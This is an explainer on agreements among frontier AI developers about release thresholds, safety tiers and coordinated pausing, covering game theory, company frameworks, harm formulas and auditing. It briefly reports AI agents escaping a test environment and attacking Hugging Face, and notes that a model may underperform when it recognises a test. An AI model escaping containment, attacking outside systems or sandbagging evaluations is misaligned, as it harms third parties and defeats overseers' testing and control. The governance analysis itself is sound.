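# Agreements among AI developers on release thresholds and safety tiers, and the incentive to break them

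## What an agreement on release thresholds and safety tiers is

In an agreement on release thresholds and safety tiers, several developers of artificial intelligence (AI) promise one another that once a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, its developer will release it, use it or develop it further only under stated safeguards. The subject draws on safety testing, competition law and, above all, game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

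The parties are frontier developers, which are companies that train AI models among the most capable at the time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A developer that has joined is called a signatory. Governments and outside evaluators may also take part as referees or testers, but the promise does not bind them.

### Thresholds, tiers and release conditions

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous capability at which a developer's duties change. The law firm Holland & Knight gives a hypothetical example in a 2026 analysis. If a model could exploit software vulnerabilities on its own at a certain success rate, its developer would have to obtain certain alignment certifications for it before training it further or deploying it. (Alignment is the fit between what a system does and what its developers intend.) An agreement can set several thresholds in increasing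 order, and each level, together with the safeguards it requires, is a safety tier.

Many of the safeguards concern the release condition, which is how a developer makes a model available. The narrowest form is internal use only. A developer can also give access to a group of vetted users, or open a public API, an interface through which customers send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. The widest form is open weights, where anyone may download the numbers that make up the model and run it. Once others have copied the weights, the developer cannot undo a mistaken release.

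Signatories can agree on a minimum threshold and safeguard while remaining free to adopt stricter rules. *Coordinated pausing*, which Alaga and Schuett wrote at the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out an early design for this kind of agreement. Developers test models for dangerous capabilities, and if a model fails, they coordinate a pause among themselves.

A single company can set similar tiers for itself, and several have. In its statement on the Paris AI summit, Anthropic dates its Responsible Scaling Policy to September 2023 and calls it the first policy of its kind. By the summit, more than 16 companies had committed to follow safety and security plans. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, California and New York law already require frontier developers to publish a safety framework.

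Such a policy has no counterparty. The company that wrote it can rewrite it, for instance because a rival has released something stronger, and owes no competitor an explanation. In an agreement, each signatory holds back partly because the others have promised to do the same. Breaking the agreement while others keep it, openly or in secret, is defection, and it harms the companies that kept their word. The pledge to follow safety plans falls between a company policy and an agreement. The companies all promise to have a plan, but each writes its own, so the pledge does not give them a shared threshold.

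### Limits on release, on internal use and on development

Public debate often uses "pause" or "slow down" for three different restrictions.

A release limit governs who outside the company may use a model. In 2026 OpenAI delayed the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. It did so after US officials found capabilities in the model like those that had led them to restrict two Anthropic models, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

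A limit on internal use restricts what a company's own staff and systems may do with a model it has already built. OpenAI imposed one on itself after AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software) escaped a closed test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release. Nolan writes that OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and cut off its own researchers' access to it.

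A limit on development determines whether or how fast a company may train a more capable system. OpenAI pledges in its safety policy to pause development at its highest risk level, "critical", until it has better controls. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed a delay in training in November 2026.

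None of these examples came out of an agreement among developers, but they show how much an agreement's effect depends on which limit it contains. Holland & Knight put the number of agents in the July incident at about 1,200, roughly 95 percent of them running the internal prototype. A rule that covered only release would not have applied to nearly all of those agents. It would also let a developer secretly use its best model to build the next one. A company that withholds a finished model gives up revenue but keeps its technical lead, while a company that stops training risks that lead and so has more to fear if a rival breaks the agreement.

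### Why careful developers might still race

The standard account of the problem comes from *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI. Careful development takes money and time because a company has to test its systems, study their effects and sometimes abandon or delay a product. Time is worth more in a race. If one company trims its safety work to move faster, its expected rank rises and its rivals' ranks fall, which gives them a reason to trim theirs as well. Once every company has done so, they stand in roughly the order they would have had anyway, but with riskier systems. In the extreme case, winning the race is worth almost nothing.

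Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem: all the companies would be better off if they all cooperated, but each believes it would do better by defecting. Cooperating here means maintaining an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and companies that do so can still compete hard over everything else. Some collective action problems benefit the public, as when a price war between companies lowers prices for customers. The case for letting AI developers coordinate therefore rests on harm to outsiders as well as to the companies.

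Pharmaceutical firms also gain from reaching the market early, but drug safety has not seen a similar collapse. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make firms in established industries bear more of the cost of unsafe products. These forces limit how far competition can lower safety.

The argument depends on there being at least a moderate advantage to being first, and Askell and colleagues concede that there may not be one. Late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies find that these benefits often outweigh a head start. Askell and colleagues also assume that companies are motivated only by profit, which they do not believe but use as a kind of worst case.

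### The same problem as a game

A payoff is the overall value a developer places on an outcome. If two developers can each be careful or careless, there are four possible outcomes. The table below gives one developer's payoffs, and the rival's are the same with the roles reversed. The letters follow Askell and colleagues, and the numbers are only illustrative.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
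|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careful** | a = 4 | b = 0 |
| **Developer is careless** | c = 5 (or 3) | d = 2 |

Let p be the probability, in the developer's own estimate, that the rival will be careful. Being careful pays when

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d.

In the first case, c = 5. If the rival is careful, a developer gets 5 by being careless and 4 by being careful. If the rival is careless, it gets 2 by being careless and 0 by being careful. Carelessness is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other player does. Both developers choose it and get 2 each, although each could have had 4. That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, because no player can gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. A game with this structure is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not help, because even a developer certain that its rival will be careful does better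 by cheating.

If c = 3, a developer gains less by running ahead of a careful rival than by joining it. This is a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. It has two Nash equilibria, one where both developers are careful and one where both are careless, and which one they reach depends on how much they trust each other. The inequality becomes 4p > 3p + 2(1 − p), or p > 2/3. A developer that wants everyone to be careful, but is only 60 percent sure its rival will be, will still be careless, only because it fears being careful alone.

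The definition that Askell and colleagues use covers both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. They adapted an older definition that fits only the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting "regardless of what others do", and replaced those words with "given what we expect others will do". The difference between the games matters in practice because reassurance can be enough in a stag hunt, while in a prisoner's dilemma somebody has to change the payoffs.

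Askell and colleagues list five things that favour cooperation, and each is a quantity in the inequality:

- more trust that the other side will cooperate (a higher p);
- a larger gain from mutual care (a higher a);
- a smaller loss from being careful alone (a higher b);
- a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival (a lower c);
- a worse result when everyone is careless (a lower d).

Close competition works against cooperation, since a small lead makes it more tempting to exploit a careful rival.

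Mechanism design is the study of how to choose rules so that self-interested players end up at a desired outcome. A fine is the simplest example. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a penalty of 2 for carelessness lowers c from 5 to 3 and d from 2 to 0. A player then does better by being careful if the rival is careful, and no worse if the rival is careless. The hard part, in AI as elsewhere, is observing the carelessness, which has to happen before anyone can be fined.

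Repetition can also discourage cheating, because the same players meet again and can respond to earlier conduct. With c = 5, a developer that cheats gains 1 in that round but loses 2 in each later round if its rival is careless from then on. Askell and colleagues note that repetition may thus make a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt. They also warn that if AI progress becomes very rapid, the race may be closer to a single round, which would weaken the threat of later retaliation. This warning looks more pressing now than it did in 2019.

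In the model, each company also has only two choices, defects only on purpose, and can see exactly what the other does. Real developers can be more or less careful, neglect safety without noticing, and may disagree about whether someone has broken an unclear promise.

### How the question became practical in 2026

For several years this was mostly a matter for researchers. In July 2026 employees of the frontier developers took it up publicly in the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Pacing means holding capability back so that safety work keeps up, as opposed to racing, or developing at full speed. The statement's site listed 1,171 signatures in one early count, and the total passed 1,200 by 29 July. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. They said that every company and country is under intense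 pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to pace the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they disagreed about a good deal. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, valued the statement for establishing "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. In the stag hunt, such a letter can raise p. When Gold (2026) asked for comment for *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, OpenAI and Anthropic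 welcomed the idea of pacing, while Meta declined to comment.

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and said that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the construction of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. And the Hugging Face incident had persuaded him that a more capable swarm, equally misaligned, could do catastrophic damage. He had seen little sense in a slowdown in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from their failures. Now, he argued, even an extra year or two would let alignment research reduce the risk greatly. His plan has three steps:

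1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they can verify its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this at once, on its own.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

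An agreement on thresholds and tiers falls under the part of the plan that covers coordination among developers in democratic countries. In Holland & Knight's reading, this part could include capability checkpoints and limits on computing power, training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei also saw a limit to what such coordination can achieve, writing that if American companies slow by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

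The replies came within nine hours. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That is narrower than what Amodei had asked for, because it would limit release rather than slow development.

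The firm commitments concerned evaluators, whom a company can admit without an agreement with its competitors, and no one had yet accepted a common threshold. The executives' statements are also consistent with either game. A chief executive can sincerely prefer all companies slowing down to none doing so (a above d) and still want to run ahead once the others have slowed (c above a). David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said that a refusal would expose a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules shaped to benefit the industry. A refusal would be consistent with his suspicion, but sincere companies in a prisoner's dilemma would also refuse.

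Critics mainly object that such rules help the largest firms, because only rich and established companies can easily comply, as *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues in The American Conservative.

By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) was calling for a law based on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He said Anthropic had already taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. He also reported that the company had begun work with embedded evaluators and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had called for similar steps across the industry.

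## How tiers are defined and made comparable between developers

The capability thresholds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have set for themselves measure different things, so they are hard to merge into one rule.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All except Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's set capability thresholds. The policies most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Most companies describe their thresholds in words, while xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores.

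Developers can use the same label for different levels of risk. OpenAI rates a model High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Microsoft, which also uses the labels High and Critical, would rate the same model one or the other depending on how much training the novice has. The European Union's Code of Practice requires signatories to define measurable tiers, and California requires large developers to publish their thresholds, but both let developers choose the thresholds, so these differences can remain.

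### The tiers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) sets the three companies' wording side by side. The table paraphrases that wording from OpenAI's April 2025 framework, Google DeepMind's from September 2025 and Anthropic's from April 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyberattacks** | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities. Critical: does this for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks given only a general goal. | No tier | One tier: helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". |
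| **Biological weapons** | High: gives novices meaningful help with known threats. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production cycle without people. | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons. CB-2: helps stronger teams to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. | One tier: helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale. |
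| **Automated AI research** | Produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months. | AI progress runs at twice the expected rate, plausibly because of automation. | Use of the model makes AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. |

Some of this wording may already be out of date. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and the company's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists updated thresholds for automated research and for novel weapons. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also has a second set of tiers in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, which includes tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control. The tiers in the table come from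 OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks neither risk as a category of its own.

The mismatch is clearest for cyberattacks. OpenAI's tiers depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's tier depends on how much harm would follow. A model that automates break-ins reaches OpenAI's High tier on that skill alone, but it might add little harm if few attackers could access it. Anthropic once listed dangerous cyber skills in its policy but said the exact threshold was unclear. It dropped the category in February 2026, though it still tests for those skills.

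The companies also use different baselines to judge how much a model helps someone create a biological threat. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI.

Developers sometimes apply a tier before they have proof that a model meets it. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High for biology while saying that it had no definitive evidence, and Anthropic applied CB-1 provisionally to Claude Opus 4. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra. An agreement would have to set the burden of proof as well as the threshold, because a developer that waits for evidence will apply the same tier later than one that acts on doubt.

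On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical cyber threshold. With the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. When Anterola and colleagues compared the frameworks in July, neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind had an equivalent tier. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already called the High cyber threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. It warned that AI might greatly strengthen human attackers before it automated their work.

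The three companies' definitions are most alike for the lower biological tier, where all describe a person of modest skill or means. Agreement on wording is weak, though, if the company that wrote it does not apply it literally, because a rival that had signed up to the same wording would not know which reading bound it. In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic said that many models already gave "significant help" on a literal reading of CB-2. It said this reading did not match the risks the policy was about and that it would probably revise the text.

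### Expected harm as a common unit

To a common floor, the minimum that signatories may exceed, Anterola and colleagues add a shared way of measuring, so that outsiders can check whether a model has reached it. For deliberate misuse their unit is expected harm, the average harm per year once each outcome is weighted by its probability. For one type of attack,

expected harm = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds and h is the average harm per success. AI can change any of the three. The additional harm is the difference from a world without AI:

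additional harm = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀),

with 1 marking the values with AI and 0 those without. Adding up all types of attack gives the total for a model that anyone can use through a public API. For any other release condition, Anterola and colleagues multiply that total by a number s, which is 1 for a public API, lower for restricted access and possibly higher for open weights.

Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year at some kind of attack, and each success does $1 million of harm. A new model released through a public API raises the success rate from 1 to 2 percent, so expected harm rises by $100 million a year, from $100 million to $200 million. If the multiplier is 0.3 for vetted users and 3 for open weights, restricted access adds $30 million and open release adds $300 million. A floor set at $200 million of additional harm then bars only open weights.

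Because the factors multiply, errors in them compound. If the model also doubled the number of attempts, expected harm with AI would be 20,000 × 0.02 × $1 million = $400 million. The additional harm would be $300 million, and the same floor would also bar the public API.

### The cyber estimate

Anterola and colleagues applied the method to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026. They started from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world about $500 billion a year, and divided that sum among ten kinds of attack, from mass phishing to the strategic compromise of a country.

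They then estimated how many attempts a public model would add and how many of those would succeed. For ransomware and similar break-ins at large companies, they assumed 50,000 attempts a year without AI and 10 percent more with it. Of the 5,000 extra attempts, 60 percent would succeed and cost $4 million each, for a total of $12 billion. The total for all ten kinds of attack is $67.9 billion.

| Release condition | Multiplier | Additional harm per year |
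|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public API with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| API for vetted users | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

The ranges reflect differences between attackers. Vetting keeps out most casual criminals, but a state can pose as a legitimate customer. Behind each multiplier is another formula,

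s = A × C × T × D + L.

Here A is attackers' access to the model, C is how much of its capability remains available to them, T is how many attempts they can make, D is the chance that nobody detects the misuse, and L is leakage, such as theft of the model.

For comparison, Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion, the level of property damage at which California law treats an incident as catastrophic. To stay below it, a developer would have to cut exposure to 1/67.9 (about 1.5 percent) of the public-API level. They present this reduction as a target for auditors and do not claim that any existing vetting scheme achieves it.

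Developers can measure some of these quantities. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of vetted access for security professionals. The company then tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multistage cyber operations, with five attempts at each, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Without vetted access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Four attempts succeeded with Defense Access, which is for work such as malware analysis, and 34 succeeded with Red Team Access, which is for people authorised to simulate attacks.

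These results bear mainly on C. An auditor cannot learn from them how many criminals would pass the vetting or how well a determined attacker could get around the blocks.

The multiplier for internal use is the least convincing. Anterola and colleagues consider insiders, break-ins and theft, but leave out harm that a model does without a human attacker, as in the attack on Hugging Face. In November 2026 OpenAI published a safety document that distinguishes two stages of internal use, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). In the research stage the model stays in an isolated environment. Later, staff use it for ordinary work, and it can reach the internet and the company's source code and internal messages. A single multiplier does not fit both stages well.

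### Are the numbers falsely precise?

The $67.9 billion total is much less exact than it looks. Anterola and colleagues describe their parameters as illustrative priors, meaning provisional guesses that better evidence should replace. The $500 billion starting figure has a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and every dollar result rises or falls with it. They chose the values for the ten kinds of attack to add up to that figure, and they cite no measurements for the multipliers. They also give two estimates of the success rate for break-ins at large companies, 60 percent from a test of the model and 8.4 percent from multiplying the probabilities of the separate stages, and they don't resolve the difference.

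The estimate also leaves out how AI helps defenders. About 73 percent of the total comes from phishing, fraud and other high-volume crime, where Anterola and colleagues think defensive AI is most mature. If defenders prevented all of those losses, $18.25 billion would remain, still far above $1 billion. Another simplification makes the estimate too low, because it includes only the attempts that AI adds and assumes existing attackers gain nothing from the model. If the 50,000 existing break-in attempts succeeded 60 percent of the time instead of 50, that would add $20 billion.

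A more awkward problem with a $1 billion limit is that it cannot separate the dangerous models from the rest. On the same assumptions, even a public model that never completes the test break-in adds $49.9 billion of harm, about fifty times the limit. The comparison also sets a year of mostly small crimes against a legal figure for a single incident, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge.

The objection also applies to verbal thresholds. "Severe scale" and "meaningful" help rest on similar guesses, and nobody can vary those guesses to see what changes. With the formula, two developers who disagree about open weights can find out whether they differ over the number of attackers, the success rate or the multiplier. This helps in a negotiation and gives auditors a list of things to measure. But a dollar limit would work poorly in a signed agreement as long as signatories can defend inputs that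 differ by a factor of ten.

### A cyber floor based on a test

Anterola and colleagues base their proposed cyber floor on a cyber range, a simulated network where testers can safely run attacks, rather than on the dollar figures. The range they chose requires a 32-step attack on a company's network. A model reaches the floor when its rate of completing the whole attack is distinguishable from zero. Testers must fix the surrounding software and a budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) in advance, because models complete more of the attack when they have more tokens. No model completed the attack before 2026.

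Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, a rule intended to keep one lucky run from deciding the matter. But with the interval they chose, Clopper–Pearson, the lower end is above zero whenever there is at least one success, so one lucky run is still enough. A model that truly succeeds 5 percent of the time has about a 40 percent chance of at least one success in ten attempts. Requiring the lower end to exceed 1 percent would work better, because one success in ten would fall short and two would pass.

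Small samples also make failures hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten of its attempts, but that result is compatible with a true success rate as high as 31 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

### GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview

Anterola and colleagues use two models from April 2026 to show what happens without a shared floor. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. It had completed the range in 2 of 10 attempts, according to the test report OpenAI published with it. OpenAI classified the model as High, introduced safeguards and launched a trusted-access programme. Anthropic had published its results for Mythos Preview on 7 April. That model completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts and met OpenAI's definition of High, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber tier. Under the proposed floor, both companies would have had to strengthen their safeguards.

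The gap between the two models is less certain than it appears from those scores. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported 3 completions out of 10 for Mythos Preview in April, and the score of 6 comes from a later evaluation. With only ten attempts each, a 3 is practically the same as GPT-5.5's 2. The floor applies whether Mythos Preview's score is 3 or 6, since both are above zero, but using the 3 would lower the estimate of additional harm from $67.9 billion to $58.9 billion.

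Anthropic limited access to Mythos to a group of organisations that secure critical software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Its customers were therefore no less protected for the lack of a tier. But a competitor deciding whether to hold back its own model could not rely on the restriction, because Anthropic could have lifted it without breaking any promise.

Models from two leading companies had already passed this floor when Anterola and colleagues proposed it, so its main use now would be to hold later entrants to the same standard. Anterola and colleagues also describe higher steps for models that discover vulnerabilities on their own and for models that break into well-defended targets on their own. They do not give an exact trigger for either step, although OpenAI's Critical tier falls in this range.

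### Why biology has no usable floor yet

Anterola and colleagues could not derive a floor for biological weapons, even though the companies' wording agrees most closely there. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the probabilities of success. If any stage has a 1 percent chance of success, the whole attack has at most a 1 percent chance, however much a model helps with the other stages. When an attacker can choose between several routes through a stage, the chance of getting past it is higher than for any single route, so simply multiplying one probability per stage can understate the danger.

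Most tests cover the stages that depend on knowledge. The best models score about 52 percent on a virology test on which experts average about 22 percent. There is much less evidence about the whole process. Anthropic ran trials to measure how much its models improved people's plans, and decided in advance to treat a twofold improvement as a warning signal. The improvement was 1.82-fold with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97-fold with Opus 4.5, but Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so these changes may be noise. A model that recognises a test may also perform below its ability.

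Analysts can correct a bad estimate of cybercrime risk against records of actual attacks, but sophisticated biological attacks are too rare for such a record to exist. Laboratory automation may also weaken the physical obstacles to these attacks. Anterola and colleagues say a floor would need expert estimates of how much a model helps with the difficult physical stages, with the uncertainty stated. Those estimates did not exist when they wrote. For now, signatories could agree on the wording of a biological weapons threshold, but each would have to judge for itself whether a model met it.

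### A break in the trend of AI progress

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues base the threshold on a sudden acceleration in AI progress rather than on expected harm, which nobody has the experience to estimate. Their proposed threshold is progress at five or more times the earlier trend for at least three months. They consider automated AI research the only domain where a common floor is achievable now.

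OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds describe the same amount of extra progress if OpenAI's "several months" means three. Let r be the normal amount of progress in a year. Anthropic's threshold is progress at twice the normal rate for a year, which gives 2r, or r more than normal. OpenAI's is progress at five times the normal rate for several months. Three months at that rate gives 5r/4 instead of the normal r/4, which is also r more than normal. Google DeepMind's phrase, "substantially accelerating", is vague enough to be consistent with both.

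To measure progress they propose the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. If C is a model's score and t its release date, the rate of progress between an older and a newer model from the same company is

rate = (C_new − C_old) / (t_new − t_old).

The company reaches the floor if this rate is at least five times the baseline and the two releases are at least three months apart. The baseline has to come from a fixed period. Otherwise a steady acceleration would raise the baseline along with the rate, and the rate might never reach five times the baseline.

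Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's own version of the index, and Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145. That is a rise of 43.6 points a year. As a baseline, Anterola and colleagues used the rise from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 16.4 points a year. The newer rate is 2.7 times the baseline, which is below the floor.

This test is easier to apply than the other two, but it responds late. It measures acceleration that earlier models helped produce, before the newest model has contributed anything. It also relies on release dates, which a company can postpone. A faster trend might also come from more computing power rather than automation, although Anterola and colleagues argue that rapid progress calls for extra care whatever its cause.

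The floor is also more permissive than the calculation suggests. The two companies' thresholds imply the same excess progress, r, only if the acceleration lasts exactly a year in one case and three months in the other. A company that ran at four times the trend for a whole year would gain 3r of excess progress without ever reaching the floor. Signatories could fix this by measuring accumulated excess progress instead of speed, with a limit of r. By that measure, Anthropic had gained about 0.6r between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview.

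## What a developer must do when a model reaches a tier

After signatories agree on a threshold, they must still decide which activities stop when a model reaches it, whether the duty binds one developer or all of them, who rules on doubtful cases, and what ends the restriction. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett worked through these choices for a pause. Several later proposals replace the pause with a milder duty, such as a limit on computing power or a waiting period.

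### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett's scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers evaluate each frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their work on similar models.
4. The first developer isolates the model, works out why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls on its use.
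5. Developers resume work once they reach a safety threshold.

The pause requires a developer to stop training the failed model and developing similar ones, deploy none of them, restrict access to similar models already on the market, and publish no related research. Nobody can restrict access to a model once its weights are public, so signatories would have to keep all their frontier models behind an API even before any model has failed a test.

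Alaga and Schuett leave the word "similar" undefined, though they mention architecture, size, training data and computing power as possible criteria. If the definition is narrow, a rival could keep working on a model of a different design that is about to acquire the same dangerous skill, but a broad definition could let a single company's test result stop the whole industry.

Developers could also abuse the trigger. A leading developer might falsely report a failure to delay its competitors, while one that has fallen behind might want a pause to catch up. Alaga and Schuett suggest transparent tests and whistleblower protection, since faking a failure would probably involve several teams.

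Capability could also jump when a pause on training large models ends, because researchers can keep improving their methods on small models and apply them once they regain full computing power. Alaga and Schuett therefore want the pause to slow capability research too. This is hard while safety work continues, because some safety techniques also make models more capable. They suggest limiting the data and computing power available for safety work during a pause.

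### Four ways to bind developers to a pause

| Version | Who tests | Who checks compliance | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary pausing** | Developers or a third party | Only the public and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| **Pausing agreement** | An auditor | The other signatories | The signatories together |
| **Shared auditor** | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor |
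| **Legal duty** | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

In the voluntary version, developers publish their test results before release, and outsiders press for a pause if the results look bad. This is close to what companies already did in 2023, but a single developer that ignores the pressure could cause severe harm.

A pausing agreement is a contract with penalties. It is the version most exposed to competition law, and a determined developer could still pay the penalty and keep training, because in many jurisdictions it is hard to force a party to do what it promised. Alaga and Schuett also describe a variant in which an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, makes pausing a condition of membership.

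With a shared auditor, each developer signs a contract with the auditor instead of with its competitors. The auditor applies the same tests and thresholds to everyone, tells the other developers when a model fails, and gives permission to resume. Alaga and Schuett consider this the best compromise between what would be good for society and what companies might accept. In the long run, they want a legal duty, which offers the strongest enforcement but takes longer to introduce and gives companies a chance to lobby for weaker rules.

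### Competing auditors

The shared auditor may not stay the only one, because auditing is profitable and other firms would enter the market. A developer would prefer an auditor that looks respectable and is easy to satisfy. An auditor that orders pauses could lose clients or face lawsuits over developers' lost profits. Auditors would then compete by being lenient, as developers had competed by cutting corners.

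Alaga and Schuett's design partly guards against developers choosing lenient auditors. It allows several auditors, on condition that a failure found by any one of them starts a pause for everyone. This does not help if only a developer's chosen auditor tests its models and all the auditors are lenient, because no model will fail. The rule would be stronger if every auditor could test every signatory's models, since one strict auditor would then be enough to catch a failure.

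But more auditors also mean more false alarms. Suppose each of five auditors wrongly fails a safe model 5 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. Signatories might do better to write the tests and the pass mark into the agreement, pay auditors from a common fund, and let a third party assign them. Auditors then could not win clients by being lenient.

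### What ends the restriction

Alaga and Schuett suggest making it harder to leave a pause than to enter one, with more demanding and more varied tests for resumption. Otherwise a developer could make small changes to a model and retest it until it passed by luck. They expect that whoever decides whether to resume will need some discretion. It is also unclear when states should relax limits on AI development, so Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) surveys existing international agreements and lists possible exit conditions.

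In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers agree on common limits and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone (Business Standard, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should begin.

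A common milestone would keep a signatory from declaring its own model safe and leaving early. It would also make all signatories wait for scientific progress that none of them controls, and the temptation to redefine the milestone would grow as they waited. Perplexity is easy to calculate on a fixed set of text, but later training can make a model more skilled without making it better at predicting text.

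### Limits on the use of computing power

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, set out four options for the US government in August 2026. In the simplest, described in *How to pace the US frontier*, companies would temporarily use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers, leaving none for training new ones.

The second option relaxes this. Companies would use at least 70 percent of their computing power for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish, leaving 5 percent for work on capabilities. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent on them directly, so the effective share for capabilities is 10 percent.

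Auditors with employee-like access could check these shares, but they would need to know what the computing power was for. A customer could use a company's model to generate training data and then send the data back. The proposal therefore bars companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' data.

Publication has a similar purpose. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, but a company that did capability research in the published share would pay the whole cost and give its competitors the results. But researchers might keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid leaking it. The AI Futures Project would start with a floor of about 5 percent, allow approved exceptions for details such as a model's architecture, and raise the floor once the rule worked.

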